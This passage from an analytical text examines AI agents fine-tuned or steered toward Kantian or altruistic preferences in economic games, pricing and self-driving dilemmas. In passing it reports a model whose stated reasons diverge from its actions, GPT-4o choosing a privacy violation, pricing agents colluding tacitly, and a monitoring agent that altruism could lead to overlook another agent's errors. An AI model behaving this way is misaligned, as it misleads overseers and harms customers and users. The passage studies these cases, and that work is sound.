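To create each example, they drew whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100 with T > R > P > S and solved the sequential dilemma under the agent's utility function. They assumed that the other player would cooperate 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent of the time after cooperation and 11 per cent of the time after a defection, which are the average guesses that van Leeuwen and Alger's participants made about one another in those dilemmas. The example consisted of a description of the game, a step-by-step calculation and the best plan.

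In one of their examples, the payoffs are T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. Cooperating first earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average, and defecting first earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72, so the selfish agent should cooperate first. As second mover, it should defect. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 would also cooperate first, but as second mover it would return cooperation. It values this plan at 65.3 and the selfish agent's plan at 56.6.

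Neither agent would cooperate after a defection in this game. If both players follow a plan that begins with cooperation, neither ever has to respond to a defection, so the plan's response to defection doesn't affect the Kantian term. When moves are sequential, *homo moralis* can therefore retaliate without lowering that term.

The model would learn little from many games, because an altruist or someone averse to inequality would choose the same plan as the target agent. Lu and colleagues therefore drew 80 per cent of the examples from games in which the target's plan differs from those of the other types, and chose the rest at random.

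The worked calculations contain at least one error. As printed in the paper's appendix, the template for the moral agent gives the correct imagined payoffs for cooperating after a defection, which matter only if the agent plans to defect when moving first. But the rule that follows counts those payoffs only if the agent plans to cooperate when moving first. A model trained on such text may learn the answers without learning a valid way to reach them.

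### How closely the trained agents follow their formulas

The two agents behaved differently from each other and from GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of the time each made the cooperative choice, averaged over the six sets of payoffs.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Return cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
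| Cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Invest | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Return money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

The sequential dilemma is the fairest test of the moral agent, since its training examples came from this game. At κ = 1/2, the formula prescribes returning cooperation in four of the six dilemmas and defecting in the other two. The agent always returned cooperation in those four. In the first of the other two (T = 90, R = 45, P = 15, S = 10), the players' total payoff is higher when one cooperates and the other defects than when both cooperate. The agent returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time there, so it had not simply learned to cooperate everywhere.

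In the second game (T = 90, R = 55, P = 20, S = 10), the agent always cooperated when the other player had cooperated first. Doing so gives up 35 each time and raises the combined payoff in the imagined case by only 10. With κ = 1/2, this is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates first less than 29 per cent of the time. The training examples used a probability of 33 per cent, and the trained agent guessed 90 per cent.

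Across the six dilemmas, the moral agent expected 85 per cent of others to cooperate first, although its training examples had all assumed 33 per cent. The Kantian question seems to have changed its forecast, as it does for magical thinkers. An agent that expects so much cooperation will misjudge many opponents.

The selfish agent makes a different mistake. It always cooperates first, even when its own predictions imply that defecting would earn more. In the dilemma with T = 90 and R = 45, it predicted that about half of the other players would cooperate if it cooperated first, and nearly half if it defected. Given those predictions, defecting first would earn about 50 on average, compared with 27.5 for cooperating. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened because their selection of examples favoured games in which a selfish player should cooperate first.

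Outside the sequential dilemma, both agents follow their formulas less closely. A selfish player never returns money in a trust game, but the selfish agent did so 55 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 9 per cent when Lu and colleagues left out cues about the agent's identity. The trust-game prompt in their appendix is also inconsistent about which first move gives the second player a choice, so these results call for some caution.

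In the ultimatum game, under both formulas, the responder should accept any unequal split on offer, because even the worst one gives him 15 and rejecting it leaves him with 10. People accepted that split 81 per cent of the time and untrained GPT-4o 54 per cent. The moral agent accepted it 2 per cent of the time and the selfish agent never did. Lu and colleagues write that a Kantian would propose the unequal split and accept any offer, but their moral agent always proposed the equal one.

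They also fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function to the two agents' choices.

| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Guilt, g | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Envy, e | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The training examples for the moral agent used κ = 0.5 with no guilt or envy. The agent's κ rose most of the way to that target, which is the best evidence that the training worked. But its guilt fell only from 0.61 to 0.44, so the training added Kantian concern to GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead instead of replacing it. By this measure, the agent has both motives, as people do, but with larger weights on each.

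The selfish agent's κ should have been 0, but the estimate was above the human average. The more likely explanation is the agent's habit of cooperating first. In the dilemma with T = 90 and R = 45, two players who cooperate first and defect second average 50 each, while two who always defect get 15, so the habit could easily look like a Kantian concern in the estimation. Lu and colleagues suggest instead that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, but this is unlikely to be the reason because the selfish agent's guesses were far from its own choices.

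### Vehicles that sacrifice their passengers

Lu and colleagues next tested the agents on dilemmas about self-driving cars from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. A car must either swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill a larger number of pedestrians. GPT-4o often refused to answer until the prompt stated that the situation was hypothetical. When there were 10 pedestrians and one passenger, GPT-4o and both trained agents then always judged that swerving was the moral choice, while 21 to 26 per cent of people preferred to stay on course.

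The agents differed when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In this version, the agent is asked to imagine itself in the car with a family member or a coworker, and there are 20 pedestrians. The answers below run from 0 to 100. Lu and colleagues read the human figures in the first two rows off a graph.

| Willingness to buy | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
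|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves more lives, with family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Car that saves more lives, with coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Car that protects passengers, with family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Car that protects passengers, with coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish agent's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher stakes, and the moral agent's steady answers as a Kantian rule that treats everyone alike. The first interpretation is hard to accept because the agent is a passenger in both versions and would die in both if the car swerved, and its training objective contains no concern for relatives. A selfish buyer would also want the car that protects its passengers, but this agent expressed almost no interest in it. Its answers about the other car were nearly all 0 or 100, so the average of 20 means the agent gave the top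 answer in about one session in five.

The second interpretation has more support, but the moral agent's answers about the car that saves more lives are close to those of GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may have added little to OpenAI's training. The selfish agent's answers changed more in this test, in a direction its formula does not explain.

### Lower prices than the formula implies

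In the pricing test, two firms sell similar products over 300 rounds, and a language model sets each firm's price. Making a unit costs 1. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round both firms charge 1.47, and together they earn the most by charging 1.93. The two firms' combined profit is 44.6 at the first price and 67.5 at the second. (Lu and colleagues label these figures as profit per agent, but their demand formula gives half as much for each firm.)

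Each agent saw recent prices and profits and kept written notes on its plans. One prompt, which Lu and colleagues call collusive, told the agents to maximise long-run profit and avoid anything that would undermine it. The competitive prompt set the same goal but encouraged risky experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

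| Agents | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two selfish agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Selfish agent facing a moral one | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Moral agent facing a selfish one | 1.683 | 1.490 |

Two moral agents charged the lowest prices under both prompts and went slightly below the Nash price under the competitive prompt. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. They suggest that such agents could reduce tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

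If the payoff is the firm's profit, the formula implies a higher price. An agent that asks what would happen if both firms did the same has a reason to raise its price, and at κ = 1/2 the single-round equilibrium is about 1.71. The moral agents' price of 1.436 is below what even selfish firms would charge, so they must have arrived at it in some other way.

Some of the change came from fine-tuning in general. Under the collusive prompt, the price fell by 0.20 between GPT-4o and the moral agents, and more than half of that fall also occurred with the selfish agents. The same is true under the competitive prompt. The most likely explanation for the rest is that the moral agent picked up a loose moral tone from its training examples, which repeatedly mention moral concern and "the right thing to do". In ordinary text about prices, such language usually means not overcharging customers. The pricing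 prompts did not state the Kantian formula, so the agent had to rely on whatever general tendency it had learned.

Chance could also have played a part. A difference of 0.04 is small given that each pair of agents played only three runs under each prompt and prices within a run depend on one another. Moral agents also tended to settle on a price and keep it, so the price a run happened to settle on had a large effect on the average. Training agents at several values of κ would directly test whether they follow the formula, in which case their prices should rise with κ, or a moral tone, in which case prices should stay level or fall.

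### Safety benchmarks

Fine-tuning for one purpose can make a model worse in other ways, so Lu and colleagues also ran standard safety tests. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.84. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.96. The fine-tuned model also got 97 per cent right on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, both when the question gave enough information and when the correct answer was "unknown". Its factual accuracy on SimpleQA was 0.37, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

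Surprisingly, training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas made the model much harder to manipulate. The XSTest score shows that the model did not simply start refusing everything. However, the StrongREJECT result comes from a sample of 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o itself graded most of the tests. Lu and colleagues report a single set of scores without stating whether it belongs to the selfish or the moral agent, so readers cannot attribute the improvement to Kantian preferences. Training a model to calculate before it answers might have had the same effect.

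### When moral behaviour depends on the description

A *homo moralis* agent with a fixed κ should behave the same way whenever the payoffs and available actions are the same, even if the description of the game changes. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) provides evidence on this point from tests of nine language models in a simulation called MoralSim. The models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, each in a neutral version and three versions with a moral context.

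In one of these scenarios, the model heads a technology company and decides whether to train its product on data that violate users' privacy. The company and its competitor have 100 potential new users that month. If neither violates privacy, they split the users evenly. If only one does, it gets 75 of them. If both do, the resulting scandal reduces the number of new users to 60, again split evenly. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 75, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 25. In one run, GPT-4o reasoned that violating privacy could be strategically advantageous and chose to do so.

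The moral contexts made every model more cooperative. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 per cent, o3-mini's from 20 to 47, and that of Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B from 0 to 8. Even GPT-4o-mini, the most cooperative model, made the moral choice only 76 per cent of the time. If only the description changed, a fixed κ cannot explain these increases. A designer who relied on the models' response to moral language would get a selfish agent wherever that language was missing.

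GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time as first mover in Lu and colleagues' sequential dilemma but only 20 per cent of the time in MoralSim's neutral games. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because MoralSim repeats its games and half of its opponents always defect, but nobody could have predicted one figure from the other.

Backmann and colleagues also tested how models behave when acting morally puts them at a disadvantage. In some runs, the simulation ended if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. Some models made fewer moral choices under this threat or against an opponent that always defected, though the effect varied between models. Those that kept cooperating did worse as a result. In rounds where a low payoff could end the simulation, GPT-4o stayed above the threshold every time in the neutral version but only 54 per cent of the time in the moral ones. Qwen-3-235B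 always stayed above it.

MoralSim's morality score is the rate of cooperation, including cooperation with a constant defector. A *homo moralis* agent with a small κ would therefore score low even if it followed its formula perfectly. For a designer, MoralSim is more useful as a test of consistency than as a measure of κ.

### Steering altruism inside the model

Besides changing a model's prompt or fine-tuning the model itself, a designer can intervene while it is producing an answer. At each step, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have found that some traits correspond roughly to directions in these activations. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for such a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model.

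They had the model answer each of 50 moral dilemmas with instructions that encouraged altruism, and again with instructions that encouraged self-interest. The average difference between the model's activations in the two cases was their altruism vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model played games it had not seen.

In the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide $100 and the other has no say, the unsteered model gave away $15 on average. Adding three times the steering vector raised this to $55. No value of α predicts these amounts. A linear altruist with α below 1 gives nothing, because it values a dollar for itself more than a dollar for the other player, and one with α above 1 gives everything. A designer would therefore have to calibrate the steering strength separately for each game.

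The vector also works poorly in reverse. Subtracting a small multiple of it made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more than twice the vector made the model offer more money again in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness and altruism lie along different directions inside the model. When large multiples were added or subtracted, the model's answers became less coherent and its stated reasons stopped matching its choices.

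The model's words also failed to match its actions in other ways. In a game where the model can compensate a player it has harmed, increasing the steering tripled another language model's rating of its altruism but raised the amount it paid by only half. With a similar vector for forgiveness, after a betrayal in a trust game, the model sounded more forgiving but sent less money. It explained that small amounts were a careful way to rebuild confidence. A designer who judged such an agent by its explanations would think it had become more forgiving.

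Sun and Zhang also built a vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. It shifted the model's predictions about others more than the first altruism vector did, which suggests that the model represents its own altruism at least partly separately from other people's. *Homo moralis* needs this separation, and Lu and colleagues' moral agent lost it when its forecasts of others became too optimistic. A designer might be able to steer the forecasts to correct them without changing the moral term, but Sun and Zhang tested only one small model in games played once.

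## Facing selfish opponents

An agent can predict its opponent's move correctly and still earn less than its opponent. In the running dilemma, an altruist with α = 1/2 and *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 both cooperate even when they are certain that the other player will defect, because both weights exceed the thresholds calculated earlier. The agent's principal then earns 2, while the defector's principal earns 7.

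Both agents cooperate more as selfish opponents become more common, because cooperating lowers their principal's payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against a cooperator. When they meet only their own kind, they cooperate two times in three. If half of their opponents are selfish and they cannot tell which, the altruist always cooperates and *homo moralis* does so four times in five. Their principals then average 3.50 and 3.48, while the selfish players they meet average 5.0 and 4.6. The principals earn more than the 3 that everyone earns in an entirely selfish population, as long as fewer than about two-thirds of opponents are selfish.

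An altruist accepts a larger loss when its opponent gains more. *Homo moralis*, if it can only cooperate or defect outright, instead weighs its loss against its own gain from mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection, which is R − P = 2. At κ = 1/2, it never gives up more than 2 to a defector, however much the defector gains.

### Moving in sequence

When one player moves first and an altruist sees that move before replying, the altruist has the same thresholds as before. It returns cooperation if α is at least 2/3 and cooperates after a defection if α is at least 1/4. An altruist with α = 1/2 therefore does the opposite of whatever the first mover did. Any altruist that returns cooperation also cooperates after a defection, so a selfish first mover that knows this will defect.

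*Homo moralis* chooses a whole plan before a coin toss assigns the roles. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) uses this approach for a buyer and a seller, and its framework covers any two-player game. A plan for the sequential dilemma specifies how to open, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. The table compares five plans at κ = 0.8 against an opponent that always defects. The first column of numbers gives the principal's actual earnings, averaged over the two roles. The second gives what that average would be if both players followed the plan.

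| Plan | Real payoff | If both followed it | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with cooperation, then copy the other's move | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Open with cooperation, always defect second | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Open with defection, cooperate after defection | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The Kantian agent's best plan is to copy the other player's move. As in the games that Lu and colleagues used for training, answering defection with defection doesn't lower its payoff in the imagined case, where neither player defects. In the real case, it raises the agent's payoff by 1 whenever the opponent moves first. An altruist considers only the actual opponent, and counts the 4 that the opponent would gain from its cooperation.

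Against an opponent that opens with cooperation, *homo moralis* could defect and earn 7 instead of 5. Defecting gains 2 in one of the two roles, or 1 on average, but lowers the imagined payoff from 5 to 4.5. Returning cooperation is at least as good if κ/2 ≥ 1 − κ, so κ must be at least 2/3, the same threshold as for the altruist. For any κ between 2/3 and 1, two such agents can sustain the copying plan in equilibrium. At κ = 1, the agent puts no weight on its real payoff and is indifferent about how to answer a defection.

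A selfish player that knows the plan will open with cooperation, since that earns it 5 and defecting earns it 3.

| Situation | Altruist, α ≥ 2/3 | *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| Moves second, opponent always defects | 2, 7 | 3, 3 |
| Moves second, selfish opponent knows the plan | 2, 7 | 5, 5 |

Against the informed opponent, the moral agent's principal averages 3.5 over the two roles, more than the 3 that two selfish agents earn. This requires a κ of at least 3/4, because below that the agent would rather open with defection and exploit the opponent's cooperative opening. The agent's weak point is the first move. If κ is at least 0.2, it opens with cooperation even against a known defector, because doing so raises the imagined payoff from 3 to 5.

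Laslier's theorem still holds. Copying is also an equilibrium plan for two altruists, because neither has to carry out the threat. The agents behave differently only after someone defects.

People often choose the copying plan. In *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma*, 33 of the 96 participants chose it, and 32 chose to defect throughout. Only 6 per cent did the opposite of the first mover, as an altruist with α = 1/2 would in the running dilemma. Altruism could account for the choices of about 44 per cent of participants, and *homo moralis* for about 83 per cent. However, a model that allows more patterns of behaviour will fit more people whether or not it is right.

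To follow the copying plan, the agent needs to know only what its opponent did, not what type of opponent it is. But the designer has to make the agent evaluate the plan as a whole. If the agent treated the situation after a defection as a new game and imagined a coin toss deciding which player was in which position, it would cooperate once κ reached 1/4, just as an altruist would.

Accidental defections also weaken the threat to punish defection. Suppose a first mover sometimes defects by mistake when it intends to cooperate. Answering defection with defection then lowers the imagined payoff, because two followers of that plan would sometimes punish each other's mistakes. If such accidents happen more than about 8 per cent of the time, *homo moralis* with κ = 0.8 cooperates after a defection even when it knows that this opponent always defects.

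### Where the Kantian test starts counting

Roemer's Kantian players pursue only their own payoffs, but selfish players can exploit them too. Sloev and Lianos show that the amount they lose depends on where the multiplicative test, which asks whether a player would want everyone to scale their contributions by the same factor, starts counting. In their public-good game, each player's payoff is a fixed multiple of the total contribution minus a rising cost of its own contribution. Take the example

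payoff to player i = x₁ + x₂ − xᵢ²/2

A selfish player contributes 1 whatever the other does. Two selfish players earn 1.5 each, and two Kantians that contribute 2 each earn 2.

Suppose first that the Kantian counts contributions from zero. When a selfish player contributes 1, the Kantian's test requires x₁² = x₁ + 1, so the Kantian contributes 1.62. It earns 1.31, less than it would have earned by being selfish, and the selfish player earns 2.12.

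If the Kantian measures contributions relative to the Nash level of 1, the selfish player's contribution counts as 0, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at 0. Scaling both players' contributions therefore changes only the Kantian's. The Kantian would gain by cutting any contribution above 1 back to 1, so it contributes 1 and both players earn 1.5. Two Kantians can still reach contributions of 2.

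The tables give the payoff to the player named in each row.

| Counting from zero | Against a Kantian | Against a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| **Kantian** | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| **Selfish** | 2.12 | 1.50 |

| Counting from the Nash contribution | Against a Kantian | Against a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| **Kantian** | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| **Selfish** | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In the first table, the choice between types is a prisoner's dilemma, and selfishness is the dominant strategy. In the second, a Kantian never earns less than a selfish player and earns more whenever it meets another Kantian. So even with random matching, the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable and the selfish type is not. This result is consistent with Alger and Weibull's theorem, which favours selfishness under random matching, because the theorem applies when players cannot see each other's types, while Sloev and Lianos assume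 that they can.

The result needs two more assumptions. The first is that the selfish player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does, so there is a single Nash contribution to use as the starting point. The second is that the designer knows this contribution. If she set the starting point at 0.8 instead of 1, the Kantian would contribute 1.36 against a selfish player and earn 1.44, while its opponent would earn 1.86.

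The second is that two Kantians select the efficient equilibrium. Contributing nothing above the Nash level also passes the test, so two Kantians might stay at 1.5 each and do no better than selfish players. A small extra contribution at the start could solve this if the agents adjust to each other's contributions. When the other player contributes z above the Nash level, the Kantian passes its test by contributing √z above it. If one agent starts with 0.1 extra, the other responds with 0.32, and as they take turns the extra contributions rise to 0.56, 0.75 and 0.87, approaching 1. If the other player is selfish and does not respond, the agent's extra 0.1 lowers its payoff by only 0.005.

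But a selfish player that looks ahead can exploit this procedure. By contributing 0.63 extra, it gets the Kantian to contribute 0.79 extra. It then earns 2.10, more than a Kantian would earn in its place, while the Kantian earns 1.81. The second table therefore applies only if selfish players take the Kantian's contribution as given.

### Recognising selfish players

Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, model Kantian players who switch to Nash play whenever they know they face a selfish player. In the running dilemma, two Kantians then earn 5 each and players in any other pair earn 3 each, so Kantians drive out selfish players under random matching.

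The result reverses when players cannot identify one another. A Kantian then maximises its average payoff over both kinds of opponent, assuming that selfish ones will defect and that other Kantians will do whatever it does. The developer made the same calculation earlier for agents that sometimes meet their own copies. The table compares the Kantian's resulting chance of cooperation with that of the other two agents.

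| Share of selfish opponents | Altruist, α = 1/2 | *Homo moralis*, κ = 1/2 | Curry and Roemer's Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Only the Kantian cooperates less as selfish opponents become more common, and it stops cooperating when they make up 3/4 of the population. This limits its losses, but selfish players still earn more whenever Kantians cooperate at all, for example 5 against 3.5 when the two types are equally common. Kantians would therefore decline until they made up a quarter of the population, and would then behave exactly like selfish players.

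Curry and Roemer find the same reversal in a game where chance picks one of two players to divide a sum of money. Two Kantians who know each other's type share equally. If half the population is selfish and types are hidden, a Kantian whose utility is the square root of money keeps 80 per cent, but still does worse than selfish players, who keep everything.

Kantians could try to identify one another by a signal, which the economist Arthur Robson called a secret handshake in 1990. Curry and Roemer consider this a short-run solution, because a selfish player would eventually learn the signal and use it to deceive Kantians. They think signals are also useful when others can punish. A Kantian ought to defect against a selfish player, so a defection alone doesn't show that a player is selfish. But a player that defects after giving and receiving the Kantian signal can't claim that it took its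 opponent to be selfish.

Recognition does not have to be perfect. Suppose each Kantian judges its opponent's type correctly with probability r, independently of the opponent's judgement, and cooperates if it judges the opponent to be Kantian. In the running dilemma, a population of Kantians then resists rare selfish players if r is above about 0.63. It is harder for Kantians to spread from a small share, because they mostly meet selfish players and occasionally cooperate with one by mistake. To earn more than selfish players, they must make up at least 6 per cent of the population at r = 0.9, and at least 42 per cent at r = 0.7.

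An agent that wrongly trusts a selfish player earns 2, and the opponent earns 7. An agent that wrongly suspects a Kantian of selfishness earns 7 and leaves the Kantian with 2, so the mistake looks like selfishness to the Kantian. If two Kantians suspect each other, both defect and earn 3 each, and neither can tell from its payoff that it was wrong.

### Weights that depend on the opponent

A designer could instead make the agent's altruism depend on whom it faces. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposes that player i puts the following weight on player j's payoff:

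(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two players' own degrees of altruism, between −1 and 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the opponent's altruism matters. Levine found that fixed weights (λ = 0) could not explain ultimatum experiments. Responders rejected enough unequal offers to suggest widespread spite, but spiteful proposers would have demanded more than participants did. A λ of 0.45 fitted the results.

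In the running dilemma, this formula does not protect an altruist from a selfish opponent. Two agents with the same a give each other weight a, so they need a ≥ 2/3 to cooperate fully. The weight such an agent gives a selfish opponent (aⱼ = 0) falls to a/(1 + λ), which is at least 1/3 even at λ = 1. Any weight above 1/4 is enough to make the agent cooperate with a defector, so it cooperates even if the selfish opponent defects. At λ = 0.45, an agent with a = 2/3 would defect only against a strongly spiteful opponent, with an a below about −0.68.

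A designer could choose a λ above Levine's range. With a = 0.9 and λ = 3, the agent's weight on a selfish opponent's payoff is 0.225, and it defects. But it would cooperate if it overestimated the opponent's altruism by as little as 0.04. In Levine's model, players infer each other's altruism from their actions, so a selfish player can gain by acting generously early on.

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) make the weight a player puts on the other's payoff depend on who is ahead and how the other has behaved. This weight is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when it is behind, and it falls by θ if the other has misbehaved. The player's own payoff gets the remaining weight, so the two add up to 1. A second mover in the running dilemma returns cooperation if 5 ≥ 7 − 5ρ, so ρ must be at least 0.4. It answers defection with defection if 2 + 5(σ −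 θ) < 3, so σ − θ must be below 0.2. These are the altruist's thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4, rescaled for weights that add up to 1, but separate parameters now control the two responses.

An agent with ρ = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and θ = 0.2 therefore copies the other's move, as *homo moralis* does. With θ = 0, it would cooperate even after a defection. The designer could instead leave θ at 0 and set σ below 0.2. The agent then never has to judge conduct, but it gives less help to opponents that are ahead of it, including those that have done nothing wrong.

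Charness and Rabin's experiments suggest that people withdraw help in response to how others behave. In a game from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Preferences* (2000), player B could choose 400 for both players, or accept 375 so that player A would get 750. About half of the B players made this sacrifice when A had no say. Only about 10 per cent did when A had first turned down an option worth 550 to each of them. Kindness had no comparable effect. After A had given up an option worth 800 to A and nothing to B, 38 per cent of B players made the sacrifice. Few people paid to punish, so withdrawing help seems to be the more common reaction.

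This kind of reciprocity differs from Kantian concern. When van Leeuwen and Alger added reciprocity to their utility function, their estimates of κ barely changed, but their estimates of how much people dislike being ahead or behind did change. They count a first move as misbehaviour if it rules out the outcome with the greatest joint payoff. By that standard, defecting first in the running dilemma is always misbehaviour, even when a Kantian player defects only because it mistakes the agent for a selfish one.

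In richer environments, the agent also has to work out which actions count as defection. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, train a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce the observing agent's reward. The observer treats those actions as defections and may give up some of its own reward to fine the other agent. It punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced defections. Without the network, the group's total reward in a coin-collecting game fell from 24.6 to almost zero. But an action that harms the observer need not be selfish. A vehicle that blocks a lane to let an ambulance through also delays the car behind it, and an agent trained this way could fine it.

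## Whose payoffs count, and whether principals would choose such an agent

Agents that cooperate perfectly with one another can still harm people outside their game. Whether their cooperation is welcome depends on whom it affects and whose payoffs the designer includes in their objectives.

### Two firms and their customers

Two firms sell similar products, and neither has any costs. When firm i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, firm i sells 1 − pᵢ + pⱼ/2 units. A selfish firm sets its price so that 1 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ/2 = 0, so two selfish firms each charge 2/3. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1, the price a cartel would choose.

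*Homo moralis* also considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, so its own price satisfies

(1 − κ)(1 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ/2) + κ(1 − pᵢ) = 0

Two such agents each charge 1/(1.5 − 0.5κ). An altruist with weight α on the rival's profit satisfies 1 − 2pᵢ + (1 + α)pⱼ/2 = 0 instead, and two altruists arrive at the same price with α in place of κ. As the weight goes from 0 to 1, the price climbs from 0.67 to the cartel price of 1. (The Kantian agents that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned charged low prices, but their formula does not explain why.)

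Both objectives leave out the customers. Customers' surplus is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay. With linear demand, it is 2q² when each firm sells q units. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 increases the firms' combined profit by 0.11 and reduces customers' surplus by 0.39.

If an altruist gives the customers' surplus the same weight as the rival's profit, the price becomes (1 − α)/(1.5 − α), which falls as α rises.

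| Whose payoffs count besides the firm's own | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 1.778 |
| Rival's, weight 1/2 | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.720 | 1.680 |
| Rival's, weight 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| Rival's and customers', weight 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| Rival's and customers', weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

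In the last row the price is zero, which is the cost of producing one more unit here. That maximises the total, but a firm with rent to pay would go bankrupt.

The rival and the customers need not have equal weights. At the selfish price, a small price rise by one firm adds a third of that rise to its rival's profit and costs customers two-thirds of it. If the customers' weight is less than half the rival's, the agents' concern for others will therefore raise the price. The agent can work out the customers' loss from its own sales figures, because a small price rise costs customers the rise times the number of units it sells.

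Customers are harder to include in the preferences of *Homo moralis* than in those of an altruist. They set no price, so asking what would happen if everyone charged the same price leaves them out. The designer would have to use the lottery over roles, in which the agent imagines that it might have been either firm or any of the customers. If each position is equally likely, two such agents charge the same price as two altruists with α = κ who also count customers. The agents move towards the cartel price if the lottery includes only the firms.

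### Choosing the group

The evolutionary argument for an altruistic or Kantian weight does not establish whose payoffs should count. Suppose firms copy the pricing agents that earn the most, and those agents interact only with their own kind. The stable price is then the cartel price, because customers' losses don't affect which agents spread.

A designer who decides to count everyone an action affects has to find out who they are. In the earlier example, a car loses one minute by giving way and saves another car three. If three more cars are waiting behind the first, each of them also loses a minute. An altruist that ignores the cars behind it still gives way, and the five cars together lose a net minute.

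Agents can cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Dafoe and colleagues point out that games of pure conflict almost always have only two players, because adding a third typically lets two players cooperate, if only against the other one. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that some proposals for making AI safe also rely on competition between AI systems. For example, if one agent's job is to find errors in another's work, altruism towards the other agent gives it a reason to overlook them.

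### What a principal gives up

The firms would choose agents that count the rival's payoff but not customers' payoffs. If both firms' agents have weight 1/2, each firm earns 0.480 with such agents and 0.375 with agents that also count customers.

A firm that acts alone also prefers an agent that counts its rival's profit but not its customers' payoffs, provided the rival can see what kind of agent it uses. As in the earlier example of price competition, a selfish rival raises its own price if it knows that it faces such an agent. At α = 1/2, this increases the firm's profit from 0.438 to 0.445, just above the 0.444 that each of two selfish firms earns. If the agent counts customers too, a rival that knows this cuts its price, and the firm's profit falls from 0.432 to 0.421.

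In the running dilemma, a principal gives up more payoff by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. A principal surrounded by unconditional cooperators therefore has the strongest reason to deploy a selfish agent.

A visible commitment to cooperate can still pay if some agents respond to it. Let a share r of the others cooperate only with agents they can see will cooperate, let a share k cooperate with everyone, and let the rest always defect. Compared with a selfish agent, a visibly cooperative one gains 2 against the first group, loses 2 against the unconditional cooperators and loses 1 against the defectors. It is the better choice for its principal if

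3r > 1 + k

With no unconditional cooperators, just over a third of the others must respond. If 40 per cent respond and 30 per cent cooperate with everyone, the principal does better with a selfish agent.

Some principals may also want their agents to do things they would not do themselves. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), people requested more dishonest behaviour when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action.

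### An AI that can only cooperate

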